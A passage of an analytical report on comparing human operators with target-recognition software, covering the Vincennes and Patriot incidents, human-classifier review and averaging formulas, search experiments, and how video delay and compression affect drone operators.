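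Captain Will Rogers was mostly watching the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply that books fell from the desks. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible air threat for about four of those minutes, and had less than one minute to decide once the aircraft came within ten miles.

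Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, and he doubted that it determined that decision. General George Crist, the regional commander, wrote that the air-warfare officer had described a descending attacker during the last minute and 40 seconds, and that the officer's final report "may have been pivotal".

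The crew's mistaken beliefs about the aircraft also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first announced that the aircraft had been diving outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

Some of the evidence against the aircraft was accurate but nearly worthless, because an airliner on that route could easily have behaved the same way. The aircraft was flying towards the ship, but the ship was a mile from the center line of the aircraft's airway. The aircraft did not answer the ship's warnings, but their wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. The reports of a military code and a descent would have distinguished a fighter from an airliner much better, but both reports were wrong.

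### What Aegis "identified"

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, citing Tingle's *The Human-Machine Team Failed Vincennes* (2018), write that Aegis identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after takeoff and that the crew failed to recognize this. Crowe's endorsement of the official inquiry contradicts them. He wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" and that this decision was "still a matter for human judgment".

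The tapes show that the crew could have known the aircraft was climbing, because Aegis measured altitude directly and anyone who read the number correctly several times would have seen it rise. They could only infer that it was civilian, from its climb, code, route and schedule. The code alone was weak evidence, because Iranian military aircraft had used every IFF mode and sometimes followed civil routes. Crowe went further and argued that the sensors gave no clear sign that the aircraft was not an F-14. This is fair for any single reading, but together the readings fitted an airliner better than he allowed.

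The Vincennes crew attached the label "F-14" themselves, and Aegis then kept the wrong label. This matters for an operator baseline because Aegis had displayed no correct classification for the crew to overrule, so the case doesn't show operators doing worse than a correct classifier.

### Are the two errors opposites?

The Patriot shootdowns fit the definition of automation bias because people followed a wrong classification or did not correct it. It is less certain that their trust was unreasonable, since the crews were isolated and their procedures assumed that attacks would be quick.

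Vincennes fits algorithm aversion poorly because the published evidence does not show that the crew distrusted Aegis. The air-warfare officer did not look at his display, and the petty officer apparently misread his. The crew's first error resembles automation bias, because they accepted a machine reading of a military code without confirming which aircraft had sent it. After that, they trusted one another too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita acknowledge in a note that other research on the incident points to the design of the displays and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

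Operators who distrust a good display need evidence that it is reliable, while those who don't look at it need the important number put in front of them. Crowe recommended showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

### Defaults, doctrine and organization

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita argue that similar machines can produce different errors when organizations set them up differently. Their evidence is good for Patriot, where the manual, the training and the default setting all favored quick, automatic engagement. For Aegis, they note that several sailors help identify each track, and they cite a training manual that stresses the crew's responsibility and warns that IFF equipment can fail. But that manual dates from 1991, so it cannot show what the Vincennes crew had learned by 1988.

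The inquiry gives better evidence about procedure. Under rules revised after an Iraqi aircraft hit the USS Stark in 1987, commanders did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. Task-force directives required ships to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Crist moved to correct this guidance after the shootdown. According to Crowe, the ship would probably have treated the aircraft the same way without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have counted as a possible attacker.

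By default, a Patriot engagement proceeded unless someone intervened, and the Navy treated an aircraft as hostile until someone showed otherwise. Both defaults amount to a lax response criterion, which accepts more false alarms because a missed attacker could kill many people.

Staffing also mattered. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer in the post where reports should have been double-checked. The ship had the highest readiness rating but had never been in combat, and it had missed two regional exercises because it deployed early.

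The crew's recent experience may also have encouraged suspicion. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area challenged 150 aircraft, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control center in one week that July. Crews mostly challenged aircraft that already looked suspicious, so the aircraft they challenged were not representative of overall traffic.

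### Why neither disaster gives an error rate

The Vincennes case shows that trained people can report that an aircraft is descending while their displays show it climbing, and that a large crew can pass the error along instead of catching it. The Patriot incidents show that requiring human approval does not always prevent a wrong engagement. Neither case shows how often such failures happen, because writers chose both for their bad outcomes. If another crew noticed a wrong label and held fire, probably no one wrote a case study about it.

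Patriot's rate of shooting down friendly aircraft depends on what is counted as an opportunity for error. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but many of those aircraft may never have come within a battery's view, and others may have passed several batteries. The Defense Science Board thought that the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. With one million as the denominator, the rate falls to one in 500,000.

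Even with a correct denominator, the result would be the error rate of the whole system, including radar, IFF, software, crew and headquarters. To score the crews, investigators would need to know how often the software mislabeled friendly aircraft and how often crews caught the mistake. The same two shootdowns could have occurred if the software made two such errors and crews caught neither, or if it made 200 and crews caught 99% of them. The experiments with cadets and with a robot adviser could measure how often people followed wrong advice because the researchers controlled when the advice was wrong.

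The Vincennes incident is an even weaker basis for estimating an error rate, since it involved one crew and one aircraft. It is also not evidence that software would have done better. An automatic classifier might have made the same mistake if it had received the military code and the default hostile label, or avoided it if it had relied on the climb and the civil code.

Investigators used the Navy's tapes to reconstruct what the consoles displayed and which buttons many of the operators pressed. Analysts could obtain an error rate by examining recordings from ordinary patrols in the same way, counting every wrong label, and noting whether it came from a person or a machine and who corrected it.

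## Search trials that paired people with classifiers

A human reviewer can correct a classifier's errors but can also overrule its correct answers. Suppose a classifier is right with probability p, the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors, and the reviewer spoils a share f of its correct answers. Their joint accuracy is:

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The reviewer raises accuracy only by correcting more errors than they introduce, so f must be below c(1 − p) ÷ p. The table gives this limit for a reviewer who corrects half of the classifier's errors.

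| Classifier's accuracy | Share of correct answers the reviewer can spoil before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviewer who corrects half of a classifier's errors and wrongly changes 5% of its correct answers raises accuracy from 60% to 77%, but lowers it from 95% to about 93%. Accuracy falls in the second case because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to change.

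If a reviewer always replaces the classifier's answer with their own, the joint accuracy is the reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer who is less accurate than the classifier can therefore improve on it only by recognizing when to override it.

The formula treats c and f as fixed, although people probably catch a smaller share of errors when the software is rarely wrong. Like any accuracy figure, it also treats a missed target and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose a classifier makes the same 67 reports as before, 18 of them right, in the district with 20 military vehicles among 1,000. A reviewer who rejected half of the 49 false reports would raise accuracy even if they also rejected all 18 true ones, which would make the system useless. Only two of the 933 vehicles that the classifier did not report were military. A reviewer who found one of them but mislabeled two of the 931 civilian vehicles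 would lower accuracy.

Reviewing only the reports is thus the easier way to gain accuracy, but the person cannot recover any vehicle that the software misses. A US threat-warning system called CT2WS worked this way. It showed a person about ten images a second while an EEG cap recorded brain signals that indicated which images mattered. *High Resolution, Human Cognition* (Edge AI and Vision Alliance, 2012) reports that adding the person cut false alarms from 810 an hour to 5, with 91% of targets recognized. The person therefore rejected at most 9% of the targets, and fewer if the software had missed some.

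### Cues on radar images

In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman tested whether software could help people find a Scud missile launcher in radar images. Their twelve volunteers had never operated radar professionally, though nine had taken part in similar studies. Every image contained the launcher, a truck and a communications van. The volunteers viewed 180 images both with and without cues, which were four boxes around the spots that a detection algorithm rated highest. They clicked on the object they thought was the launcher and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

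Participants were right 79% of the time both with and without the boxes. They were no faster with the boxes, but their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4. Operators who say that cueing helps them may therefore be mistaken.

The average hides large differences between images, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| What the boxes marked | Open ground | Tree line | Scattered trees | Average |
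|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes shown | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| None of the vehicles | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| All three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues concluded that cues are worse than no help when all of them are wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the 79% accuracy without boxes covers all 180 images, while the 71% with boxes covers only the 60 in which the algorithm missed every vehicle. Those 60 may have been harder for people too. Comparing accuracy on them with and without boxes would show how much harm the boxes did.

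The overall tie also depends on the mix of images, since each kind of cueing made up a third of the test. If the algorithm had missed all the vehicles in only a tenth of the images, with the rest split evenly, the same percentages would average 83%.

People did best when the van had a box on it, even though that box was technically a false alarm. They had learned in the briefing that three bright spots close together were among the best signs of a target vehicle, and three boxes made that pattern easy to see.

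The number of false alarms also affects how much the software helps. In a 1986 experiment that See and colleagues describe, people designated radar targets correctly 67% of the time without cues. They still scored 67% with software that raised three false alarms per image. Their score rose to 90% with one false alarm per image and to 93% with none.

Professional analysts also respond to how good they believe the software is. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) gave 12 expert analysts from the Israeli Air Force radar images with 10 to 18 objects each. Red rectangles marked possible targets, and the analysts knew what share of the marks were right. They also judged unmarked mirror images of each marked set.

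| Share of marks that were right | Hit rate without marks | Hit rate with marks | False-alarm rate without marks | False-alarm rate with marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

Good marks raised both hits and false alarms, and poor marks lowered both. Setter and colleagues found no significant effect on sensitivity, so the marks appear to have shifted the analysts' response criterion. With only 12 analysts, the test could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity. Setter and colleagues expect more benefit from software that gives a confidence level for each object, because analysts could then relax their criterion only where a target is likely.

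The analysts' hit rate on unmarked images varied from 58% to 69% between sets. If testers had compared marked images from one set with unmarked images from another, they could have mistaken that difference for an effect of the software. More generally, Eckstein and Irvine (2001) write in *Evaluating the benefits of assisted target recognition* that trials must separate the effect of machine assistance from everything else that affects image analysis.

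### Strong and weak observers

The radar trials compared people who had software with people who did not. A buyer who could also use the software alone needs to know whether a person with the software performs better than the software does by itself.

Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, measured all three. They asked 120 observers to find people with weapons in rendered outdoor scenes. Each scene had 20 positions where people could appear and contained up to three armed people. In some sessions, a neural network drew colored boxes that labeled each person as armed or unarmed. Deza and colleagues called observers strong if their hit rate in the first session was higher than the network's, and weak if it was lower.

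The sensitivities below are for the smallest figures. The hit rates are converted to a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, using the usual assumption that the distributions are normal and equally wide.

| | d′ | Hit rate at 2.5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong observers alone | 2.84 | 81% |
| Strong observers with the network | 3.13 | 88% |
| Weak observers alone | 2.42 | 68% |
| Weak observers with the network | 2.62 | 75% |
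| Network alone | 2.78 | 79% |

Both groups scored higher with the network, but the weak observers still did worse than the network alone. In terms of the reviewer formula, they introduced more errors than they corrected. They also spent less time on each image when the network was on, which saved effort but may have left less time for checking.

Dividing the observers into groups exaggerates the difference between them, because some observers scored above the cutoff in their first session by luck. When Deza and colleagues compared second sessions with and without the network, they found no significant change in d′. There is stronger evidence that both groups raised fewer false alarms with the network's help.

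Whether an observer counts as strong or weak also depends on the network's accuracy. Deza and colleagues stopped training the network early to avoid overfitting, and they wanted a good but imperfect system so that some observers would count as strong and others as weak. With a more accurate network, more of the same people would have counted as weak.

### Boxes or graded highlighting

A box around a possible target doesn't show how confident the classifier was. In *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, Kneusel and Mozer (2016) tested boxes against a red tint that grew stronger as the classifier's confidence rose. Paid online participants searched grayscale satellite images for McDonald's restaurants, which stood in for the targets that professional image analysts look for.

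In one experiment, 90 people could keep clicking until they found the restaurant or gave up. They found 43.9% of the restaurants without highlighting, 62.8% with boxes and 70.7% with the tint. The tint even helped people find restaurants that the classifier rated below 50% and therefore did not box. With the tint, people took 11.3 seconds to dismiss an empty image, instead of 9.4.

Another 90 people were allowed only one answer per image and learned only afterwards whether it was right. They found 18% of the restaurants without highlighting, 29% with boxes and 34% with the tint. Both kinds of highlighting also led them to report more restaurants in images that had none, but their sensitivity still improved. Pooled across people, sensitivity (d′) was 1.90 without highlighting, 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with the tint. The classifier alone scored 2.19 at the same false-alarm rate. The tint's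 advantage over boxes in individual sensitivity narrowly missed statistical significance.

In this trial, people who were less accurate than the classifier still improved on its results, unlike the weak observers in the weapon search. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that the people and the classifier had complementary skills. The classifier examined small patches and could pick out details of roofs and parking lots, while people knew that such restaurants tend to stand on major streets. In Route Fifty's *The cyborg approach to spotting mines at sea* (2015), Ryan Kastner, a computer scientist who worked on the mine search, draws a similar distinction between computers, which detect precise patterns, and people, who see the whole.

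In the weapon search, Deza and colleagues placed the figures at random, so the surroundings gave no clue about who was armed. This may be why weak observers had little to add. Real targets are rarely placed at random, and an analyst may know that a launcher needs a road and firm ground.

Kneusel and Mozer tested novice volunteers, and experts may gain less. They cite a large study of practicing radiologists, which found that computer marks did not improve the accuracy of mammogram readings on any measure.

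### Combining two independent judgments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, and did worse when it was the AI. Decision tasks, which include classification, tended to show losses.

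This complicates older advice about target recognition. Dougherty's *Automatic Target Recognition* (2005) reports that a US Air Force advisory panel concluded in 2005 that target recognition software could aid human judgment but not replace it. That is sensible when the software performs worse than its users. Letting a person overrule software that performs better can lower accuracy, though there may be legal or moral reasons to do so anyway.

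Working together need not produce the average loss found in the meta-analysis, because most of its experiments tested particular ways of doing so. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025), a later study of face recognition, shows how a less accurate person can still contribute. People judged whether two photographs showed the same face and rated their certainty, while software measured the similarity of the same photographs. Neither judgment influenced the other, and Phillips and colleagues put the two on a common scale and averaged them.

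They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve:

| | 73 people, 84 pairs of photographs | 184 people, 20 pairs of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.947 | 0.958 |
| Software averaged with every person | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Software averaged with selected people | 0.969 | 0.975 |

In the larger group, people averaged 0.796 alone. Averaging the software's judgments with everyone's gave worse results than the software alone, but averaging selectively gave better ones. The selective method combined the two judgments only if the person's own score was within 0.092 of the software's in the smaller group, or within 0.188 in the larger, and otherwise used the software's judgment.

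Phillips and colleagues chose these limits using the same data they used to measure the gain, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. A very strict limit would leave nearly every decision to the software, so the best limit was almost certain to match or beat the software alone. The rule also requires a reliable score for each person, and 20 pairs of photographs give only a rough one. A fair test would apply a fixed limit to new people and new photographs.

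Averaging works for the same reason as majority voting, because the two partners make different errors. Let d₁ be the software's sensitivity and d₂ the person's, on scales with equal spread. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if different images mislead them and 1 if the same images mislead them equally. The sensitivity of the average is:

(d₁ + d₂) ÷ √(2(1 + ρ))

The combined sensitivity is higher than the software's own only if d₂ ÷ d₁ is greater than √(2(1 + ρ)) − 1. If the person's and the software's errors are uncorrelated, the person must have more than 41% of the software's sensitivity to improve the result. This threshold rises to 73% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 100% when the errors are identical.

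In the larger face test, scores of 0.958 and 0.796 correspond to sensitivities of about 2.4 and 1.2 under the normal model. Averaging the two sets of judgments would raise the software's score from 0.958 to 0.965 if their errors were unrelated, but lower it to 0.930 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Phillips and colleagues explain their results by how close the two partners were in accuracy. They did not measure how much the partners' errors overlapped, but by the formula, their limits imply a correlation of about 0.4 in the smaller group and almost none in the larger. These rough estimates suggest why the larger group's limit could be so generous.

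Much of the harm from a weak partner comes from weighting the two ratings equally. If the person's errors are unrelated to the software's, the best weighting gives a sensitivity of √(d₁² + d₂²), which is never below the software's own. In the example, this weighting would give the person's rating about half as much weight as the software's and raise the score to 0.972. For military targets, testers would have to measure the correlation between the two sets of errors on relevant images.

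### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

An operator who reviews every case can be less accurate than one who reviews only the doubtful ones. By the reviewer formula, review raises accuracy when the classifier's chance of being right about an object is below c ÷ (c + f), where c is the share of the classifier's errors that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of its correct answers that the reviewer makes wrong. This limit is 83% when c is 50% and f is 10%.

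Suppose a classifier is right about 900 of 1,000 objects, and half of its 100 errors are among the 100 objects it is least sure about. Accuracy falls from 90% to 86% if that reviewer checks all 1,000 objects, but rises to 92% if they check only the 100 doubtful ones.

Navies have tried to divide work this way in the search for mines. In *On human perception and automatic target recognition*, Williams, Couillard and Dugelay (2014) used sonar images from a real mine-search exercise at sea. They divided the task of recognizing objects on the seafloor between human operators and algorithms in several ways, and measured recognition performance against operator effort for each. Effort matters because a search can produce more images than the operators have time to study. The researchers argue that using their strategies in existing manual systems would involve little cost and risk and could bring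 significant gains.

Referring uncertain cases to a reviewer works only if the classifier's confidence is a useful guide to whether it is right. The infrared detector that Weber tested often assigned high confidence to false detections, so many of its errors would not have reached the reviewer. A classifier used on unfamiliar scenes may have the same fault.

One alternative is to sort images by how difficult the scene is. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* describes this approach with sonar images from mine-countermeasures exercises off the Belgian coast. The researchers mapped how hard it was to recognize objects on each part of the seafloor, then used the map to divide the images between operators and software. A related study, *Underwater threat recognition*, also considered image resolution, with pixels ranging from under 5 centimeters to over 10. Both found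 that algorithms could complement human performance. This method does not depend on the classifier's confidence, but it would not send an operator the image of a new type of mine if the mine lay on an easy stretch of seafloor.

### Who answers first

Both c and f depend on when a reviewer sees the machine's answer. Marks that appear with the image can guide a search, but they can also draw attention away from the rest of the image. In one mammography experiment that Kneusel and Mozer describe, marking the wrong place led to twice as many missed targets as marking nothing. In another, marks that appeared with the image lowered radiologists' performance, while marks that appeared after a first reading had little effect.

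Asking for the human judgment first therefore prevents harm, but the radiologists gained little from the marks. The face-recognition results suggest that the gain comes from combining the answers by a fixed rule rather than letting the person decide whether to change theirs. Independent judgment also takes longer because the operator has to study every image, which gives up the time saving that Ratches considered the main benefit of aided recognition.

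In second reading, a person and a classifier judge every object separately, and another person settles their disagreements. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time, the first reader is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of objects, and the classifier will be right in about 83% of those disagreements. The person who settles them must be right more often than that to improve on the classifier. If that person is right on 90% of disputed objects, overall accuracy rises to 96.7%, but at 80% it falls to 94.4%. Disputed objects are likely to be harder than average, so testers should measure that person's accuracy on disputed objects alone.

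## Remote piloting with delayed and compressed video

In most of the trials so far, people and software judged the same images. But on a remotely piloted aircraft, an onboard classifier can read every frame straight from the camera, while the operator sees a compressed copy some time later. If the classifier scores higher, the reason may be better recognition, the operator's poorer picture, or both.

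### From the camera to the operator and back

A frame and the operator's response to it go through six steps:

1. The camera records the frame.
2. An encoder on the aircraft compresses it, sometimes after lowering the resolution or dropping neighboring frames.
3. A transmitter sends the data to a ground antenna within line of sight, or to a satellite that relays them to the ground.
4. A decoder at the control station rebuilds the picture, and a screen displays it.
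5. The operator looks, decides and moves a control.
6. The command travels back, and the camera, aircraft or weapon responds.

Link delay is the time between an event in front of the camera and its appearance on the operator's screen, plus the time the operator's command takes to reach the vehicle. It excludes the operator's thinking time.

Hobbs's chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, written at NASA's Ames Research Center, gives typical control delays. A command takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft from a nearby ground antenna, mostly because of signal processing at each end. The return signal takes about as long, so the operator sees the response about 200 milliseconds after giving the command. By satellite, the round trip can take 1,000 milliseconds or more.

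Better equipment can shorten only part of the satellite delay. A geostationary satellite is about 35,800 kilometers above the equator, so a signal takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel up to it and back down. Sending a picture to the pilot and a command back to the aircraft therefore takes at least 0.48 seconds.

The link also limits how much the aircraft can send. Before compression, the data rate is:

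pixels per frame × bits per pixel × frames per second

Grayscale video at 1,280 by 720 pixels, 8 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second produces 221 million bits a second. The encoder must compress it 55-fold to fit a link that carries 4 million bits a second. Baghal writes in a paper for the US Air Force's Air Command and Staff College that satellite capacity has not kept pace with the sensors on aircraft such as the Predator and Reaper.

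An encoder can save data by reducing any of the three terms, but the reductions affect different parts of the operator's job. Sending fewer pixels mainly makes it harder to tell what an object is, while sending fewer frames mainly makes it harder to follow the object or keep the camera on it.

### Resolution and the Johnson criteria

Predictions of what people can make out at a given resolution usually start from John Johnson's line-pair figures. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, repeat one line pair for detection and four for recognition, but give 6.4 for identification instead of the Army's later eight. At each figure, a group of observers has a 50% chance of success. In 1974 Johnson and a colleague added a curve for other numbers of line pairs:

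P = xᴱ ÷ (1 + xᴱ), where x = N ÷ N₅₀ and E = 2.7 + 0.7x

Here P is the probability of success with unlimited viewing time, N is the number of line pairs the observer can resolve across the target, and N₅₀ is the number needed for a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a camera looks straight down on a vehicle 6 meters long and 2.5 meters wide, and each pixel covers 10 centimeters of ground. The vehicle is 60 pixels long and 25 wide. The encoder then downsamples the picture by merging each four-by-four block of pixels into one, which leaves the vehicle 15 pixels long and about 6 wide. A line pair needs at least two pixels, so the number of line pairs across the width falls from 12.5 to about 3.1.

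The last column of the table uses ACQUIRE, an Army model from 1990. The model uses both dimensions of the target, combined here as the square root of its area. Its N₅₀ values for the three tasks are 0.75, 3 and 6.

| Task | Original frame, Johnson | Downsampled, Johnson | Downsampled, ACQUIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Recognition | over 99% | 31% | 86% |
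| Identification | 94% | 10% | 33% |

Both models predict that the operator will still notice the vehicle but will often be unable to identify it. Their predictions for recognition differ widely because ACQUIRE takes the vehicle's length into account. Neither model's predictions can replace a test with real operators.

Even these numbers are for good conditions. One researcher cited by Sjaardema and colleagues needed about three scan lines per line pair on his equipment, not two. In another study, detection required 0.5 line pairs in a plain scene and 2.5 in a cluttered one. Individual scores also varied, from 50% to 97% in a 1969 test with letters and numbers, and Sjaardema and colleagues found that later models still largely left out such differences.

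A deeper criticism concerns what Johnson counted. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs, in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call his criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest detail that an observer can resolve. If an image processor washes out the coarser shapes but leaves that limit in place, the predicted score stays the same although the picture is worse. Their replacement, the targeting task performance metric, adds up the visible contrast at every scale of detail:

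V = (s ÷ R) × ∫ √[C ÷ T(ξ)] dξ

In this formula, s is the square root of the target's area, R is its distance, C is its contrast with the background, and T(ξ) is the lowest contrast that a person using the system can see at the level of detail ξ. The sum includes only visible detail. Halving the contrast therefore lowers V by at least 29%, and by more if the finest detail is no longer visible.

### Compression with a still or moving camera

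Compression can remove contrast and detail without changing the number of pixels. The most complete experiments on how this affects drone operators are old. In the late 1970s the US Army was planning a small observation drone and expected enemies to jam it. Video that needs less bandwidth is harder to jam, so the Army wanted to know how much data it could remove from the video. *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System* (Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius, 1980) tested seeing and steering separately.

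In the target recognition experiment, 12 Hughes Aircraft employees viewed aerial photographs through compression equipment built for the Army drone. Each photograph contained one vehicle or a group of ten. The experimenters enlarged the photograph in 15 steps until the observer found a target and named its type, such as a tank or a jeep. The score was the number of television lines across the target's height at that moment, so a lower score was better.

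| Bits per pixel | Compression | Lines for detection | Lines for recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 6.0 | none to 3.75:1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 0.8 | 7.5:1 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 0.4 | 15:1 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

Mild compression did no measurable harm, but 15:1 compression more than doubled the number of lines that observers needed. To recognize a vehicle at that setting, an operator would have to fly in to about 40% of the original distance or zoom in 2.4 times. Zooming in by that much leaves less than a fifth of the ground in view, which makes the next target harder to find.

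Compression reduced detection almost exclusively for single vehicles. At 15:1, observers found only 76% of them even at full magnification, but found every group of ten. Agin and colleagues conclude that compression had no effect on detecting groups. Their test could hardly have shown an effect, because it started at 3.0 lines and observers found the groups at 3.1 to 3.5 lines, almost as soon as it began. A smaller starting image might have revealed a difference.

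*Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance* reports that recognition got worse at 7.5:1 compression and detection at 15:1. It describes the same video system, data rates and variables, so it is probably a second account of this experiment rather than independent confirmation.

Modern encoders preserve more of the picture for the same amount of data, so an operator today should tolerate higher compression ratios than these. They also work differently, saving most of their data by describing how each frame differs from its neighbors. When the camera pans, nearly every pixel changes, and the encoder has fewer bits for each detail.

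Bijl and de Vries (2010), in *Visual acuity, contrast sensitivity, and range performance with compressed motion video*, measured how compression with the common MPEG-2 video standard affects what people can see. Observers judged which way small triangles pointed in video from a camera that was still or turning at 1 or 2 degrees per second. The video was uncompressed or compressed to 4, 2 or 1 million bits per second. The smallest triangle observers could judge changed little, but they needed much more contrast when the camera moved and compression was high. Bijl and de Vries put these thresholds into a model of how far away observers can find military vehicles, which predicted a small loss of range with a still camera and a large one with a moving camera. They did not test the prediction on vehicles.

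The Johnson criteria can miss this kind of damage because the finest detail survives even though contrast is lost. The damage also casts doubt on another conclusion from 1980, when Agin and colleagues found no sign that compression did more harm in haze and advised that one compression setting would work equally well in any visibility. Their tests used still photographs. With a panning camera and MPEG-2, a pale truck in haze could disappear at a setting that leaves a dark truck on snow easy to see.

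Tests of compressed video should therefore include movement. *Loss of interpretability due to compression effects* (Young, Bakir and colleagues, 2010) used a rating scale in which every task that defines a level of quality involves movement.

### Steering and aiming with old pictures

A vehicle traveling at 15 meters per second (54 kilometers an hour) moves 22.5 meters, nearly four times its own length, during a link delay of 1.5 seconds. If half of the delay is in the downlink, the vehicle is already about 11 meters ahead of its position on the screen, and it will travel about another 11 meters before a command arrives. Each second the operator spends deciding adds 15 meters. Over a line-of-sight link with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the vehicle moves only 3 meters during the delay.

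An operator can recognize a truck just as well when the video arrives 1.5 seconds late, because the delay doesn't change the image. Delay harms tasks that depend on where something is now, such as keeping the camera or a laser on it. It can also affect the decision to fire, since a person may walk up to the truck after the camera records the frame, and an order to hold fire takes time to arrive.

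According to Hobbs, even delays under 100 milliseconds can affect tracking, and long or varying delays make it harder still. A pilot who moves a control and sees no response tends to move it further, then has to correct the overshoot, again with delayed feedback. People can learn how far ahead to aim when the delay is constant, but not reliably when it varies. Nearly all remotely piloted aircraft therefore automate some of the flying and leave the pilot in supervisory control.

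Prediction helps as long as the target moves as expected. An operator can aim, or the display can place a marker, 22.5 meters ahead of a vehicle on a straight road. If the driver brakes at 3 meters per second squared just after the camera records the frame, that point is 3.4 meters too far forward. If the vehicle turns a corner at full speed, the error is about 32 meters. Software on the aircraft can avoid most of this error by following the vehicle in fresh frames once the operator has marked it. The software must still match the mark on an old frame to the right vehicle in a new one, which is difficult in dense traffic.

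A low frame rate has a similar effect, because each picture becomes more out of date until the next one arrives. In their steering experiment, Agin and colleagues asked 15 employees to steer a simulated drone camera and search a strip of terrain for a dark rectangle that was larger than a tank and easy to see. Each search ended after three minutes if the employee had not found the rectangle.

| Frames per second | Seconds between frames | Distance a vehicle at 15 m/s covers between frames | Average search time |
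|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 0.13 | 2 m | 57 s |
| 1.88 | 0.53 | 8 m | 71 s |
| 0.47 | 2.1 | 32 m | 116 s |
| 0.12 | 8.3 | 125 m | 155 s |

Because of the three-minute limit, the averages understate how poorly people did at the slowest frame rates. Agin and colleagues estimated that a real drone would have 93 seconds before it flew past. Within that time, people found the rectangle in 80% of searches at the highest frame rate and 10% at the lowest.

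After each search, the operators had to bring the rectangle under a crosshair. How long this took depended heavily on the design of the controls. One group pressed a thumb control to set the camera's speed, and another used a switch that moved the camera in small steps. A third group had a predictive display, which held the ground still and showed a symbol where the camera would point in the next frame. The average times were 78.5 seconds for the first group, 60.3 for the second and 6.7 for the third. With one frame every eight seconds, the group with the predictive display always succeeded within 93 seconds, while the others succeeded in 21% and 8% of attempts. At 7.5 frames a second, all three groups did about equally well.

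The results of a test of aiming over a slow link can therefore depend largely on the control station. Veltman and Oving, in *Augmenting camera images for operators of unmanned aerial vehicles*, describe steering from the camera images alone as very difficult, partly because the zoomed view is narrow and the camera often points away from the direction of flight. *Human factors issues in UAV platform and sensor control*, an overview of research at the Dutch institute TNO, found that graphical overlays, prediction and other display changes made up for part of the loss without more data from the aircraft.

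Chen and Thropp (2007), in *Review of Low Frame Rate Effects on Human Performance*, looked for a general frame-rate threshold in more than 50 studies. They found strong support for about 15 frames a second for many tasks, with less impressive but acceptable performance at about 10. The drone experiments suggest that some tasks need fewer. Earlier research cited by Agin and colleagues found almost no loss in marking and tracking targets at 3.75 frames a second. Fifteen frames a second is a reasonable default for an untested task, but a lower rate does not necessarily impair operators.

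When bandwidth is limited, the best video settings can depend on the operator's task. Downsampling each frame fourfold in both directions cuts the number of pixels sent per second by a factor of 16, as does reducing the frame rate from 30 frames a second to 1.88. An operator identifying a parked vehicle should prefer sharp pictures at the low rate, while one following a car should usually prefer coarser pictures at the high rate. Swistak (1979), in *Bandwidth Compression*, likewise concluded that spatial resolution was the most critical element for detecting and recognizing targets.

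### Equal input or the whole system

"The classifier beat the operator" can mean that the classifier recognizes targets better in the same picture, or that an aircraft with the classifier on board does the job better than one that sends video to a distant operator. An equal-input comparison tests recognition. A whole-system comparison tests how well the job gets done, by giving the classifier and the operator what each would have on a real mission and scoring the result.

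Suppose testers measure these hit rates at the same false-alarm rate:

| | Original frames | Transmitted frames |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | 90% | 78% |
| Classifier | 85% | 70% |

On a real mission, the onboard classifier finds more targets than the remote operator (85% versus 78%) because it gets the original frames and the operator gets the transmitted ones. When both see the same frames, the operator recognizes more targets, so it would be false to write that the classifier recognizes targets better than people do.

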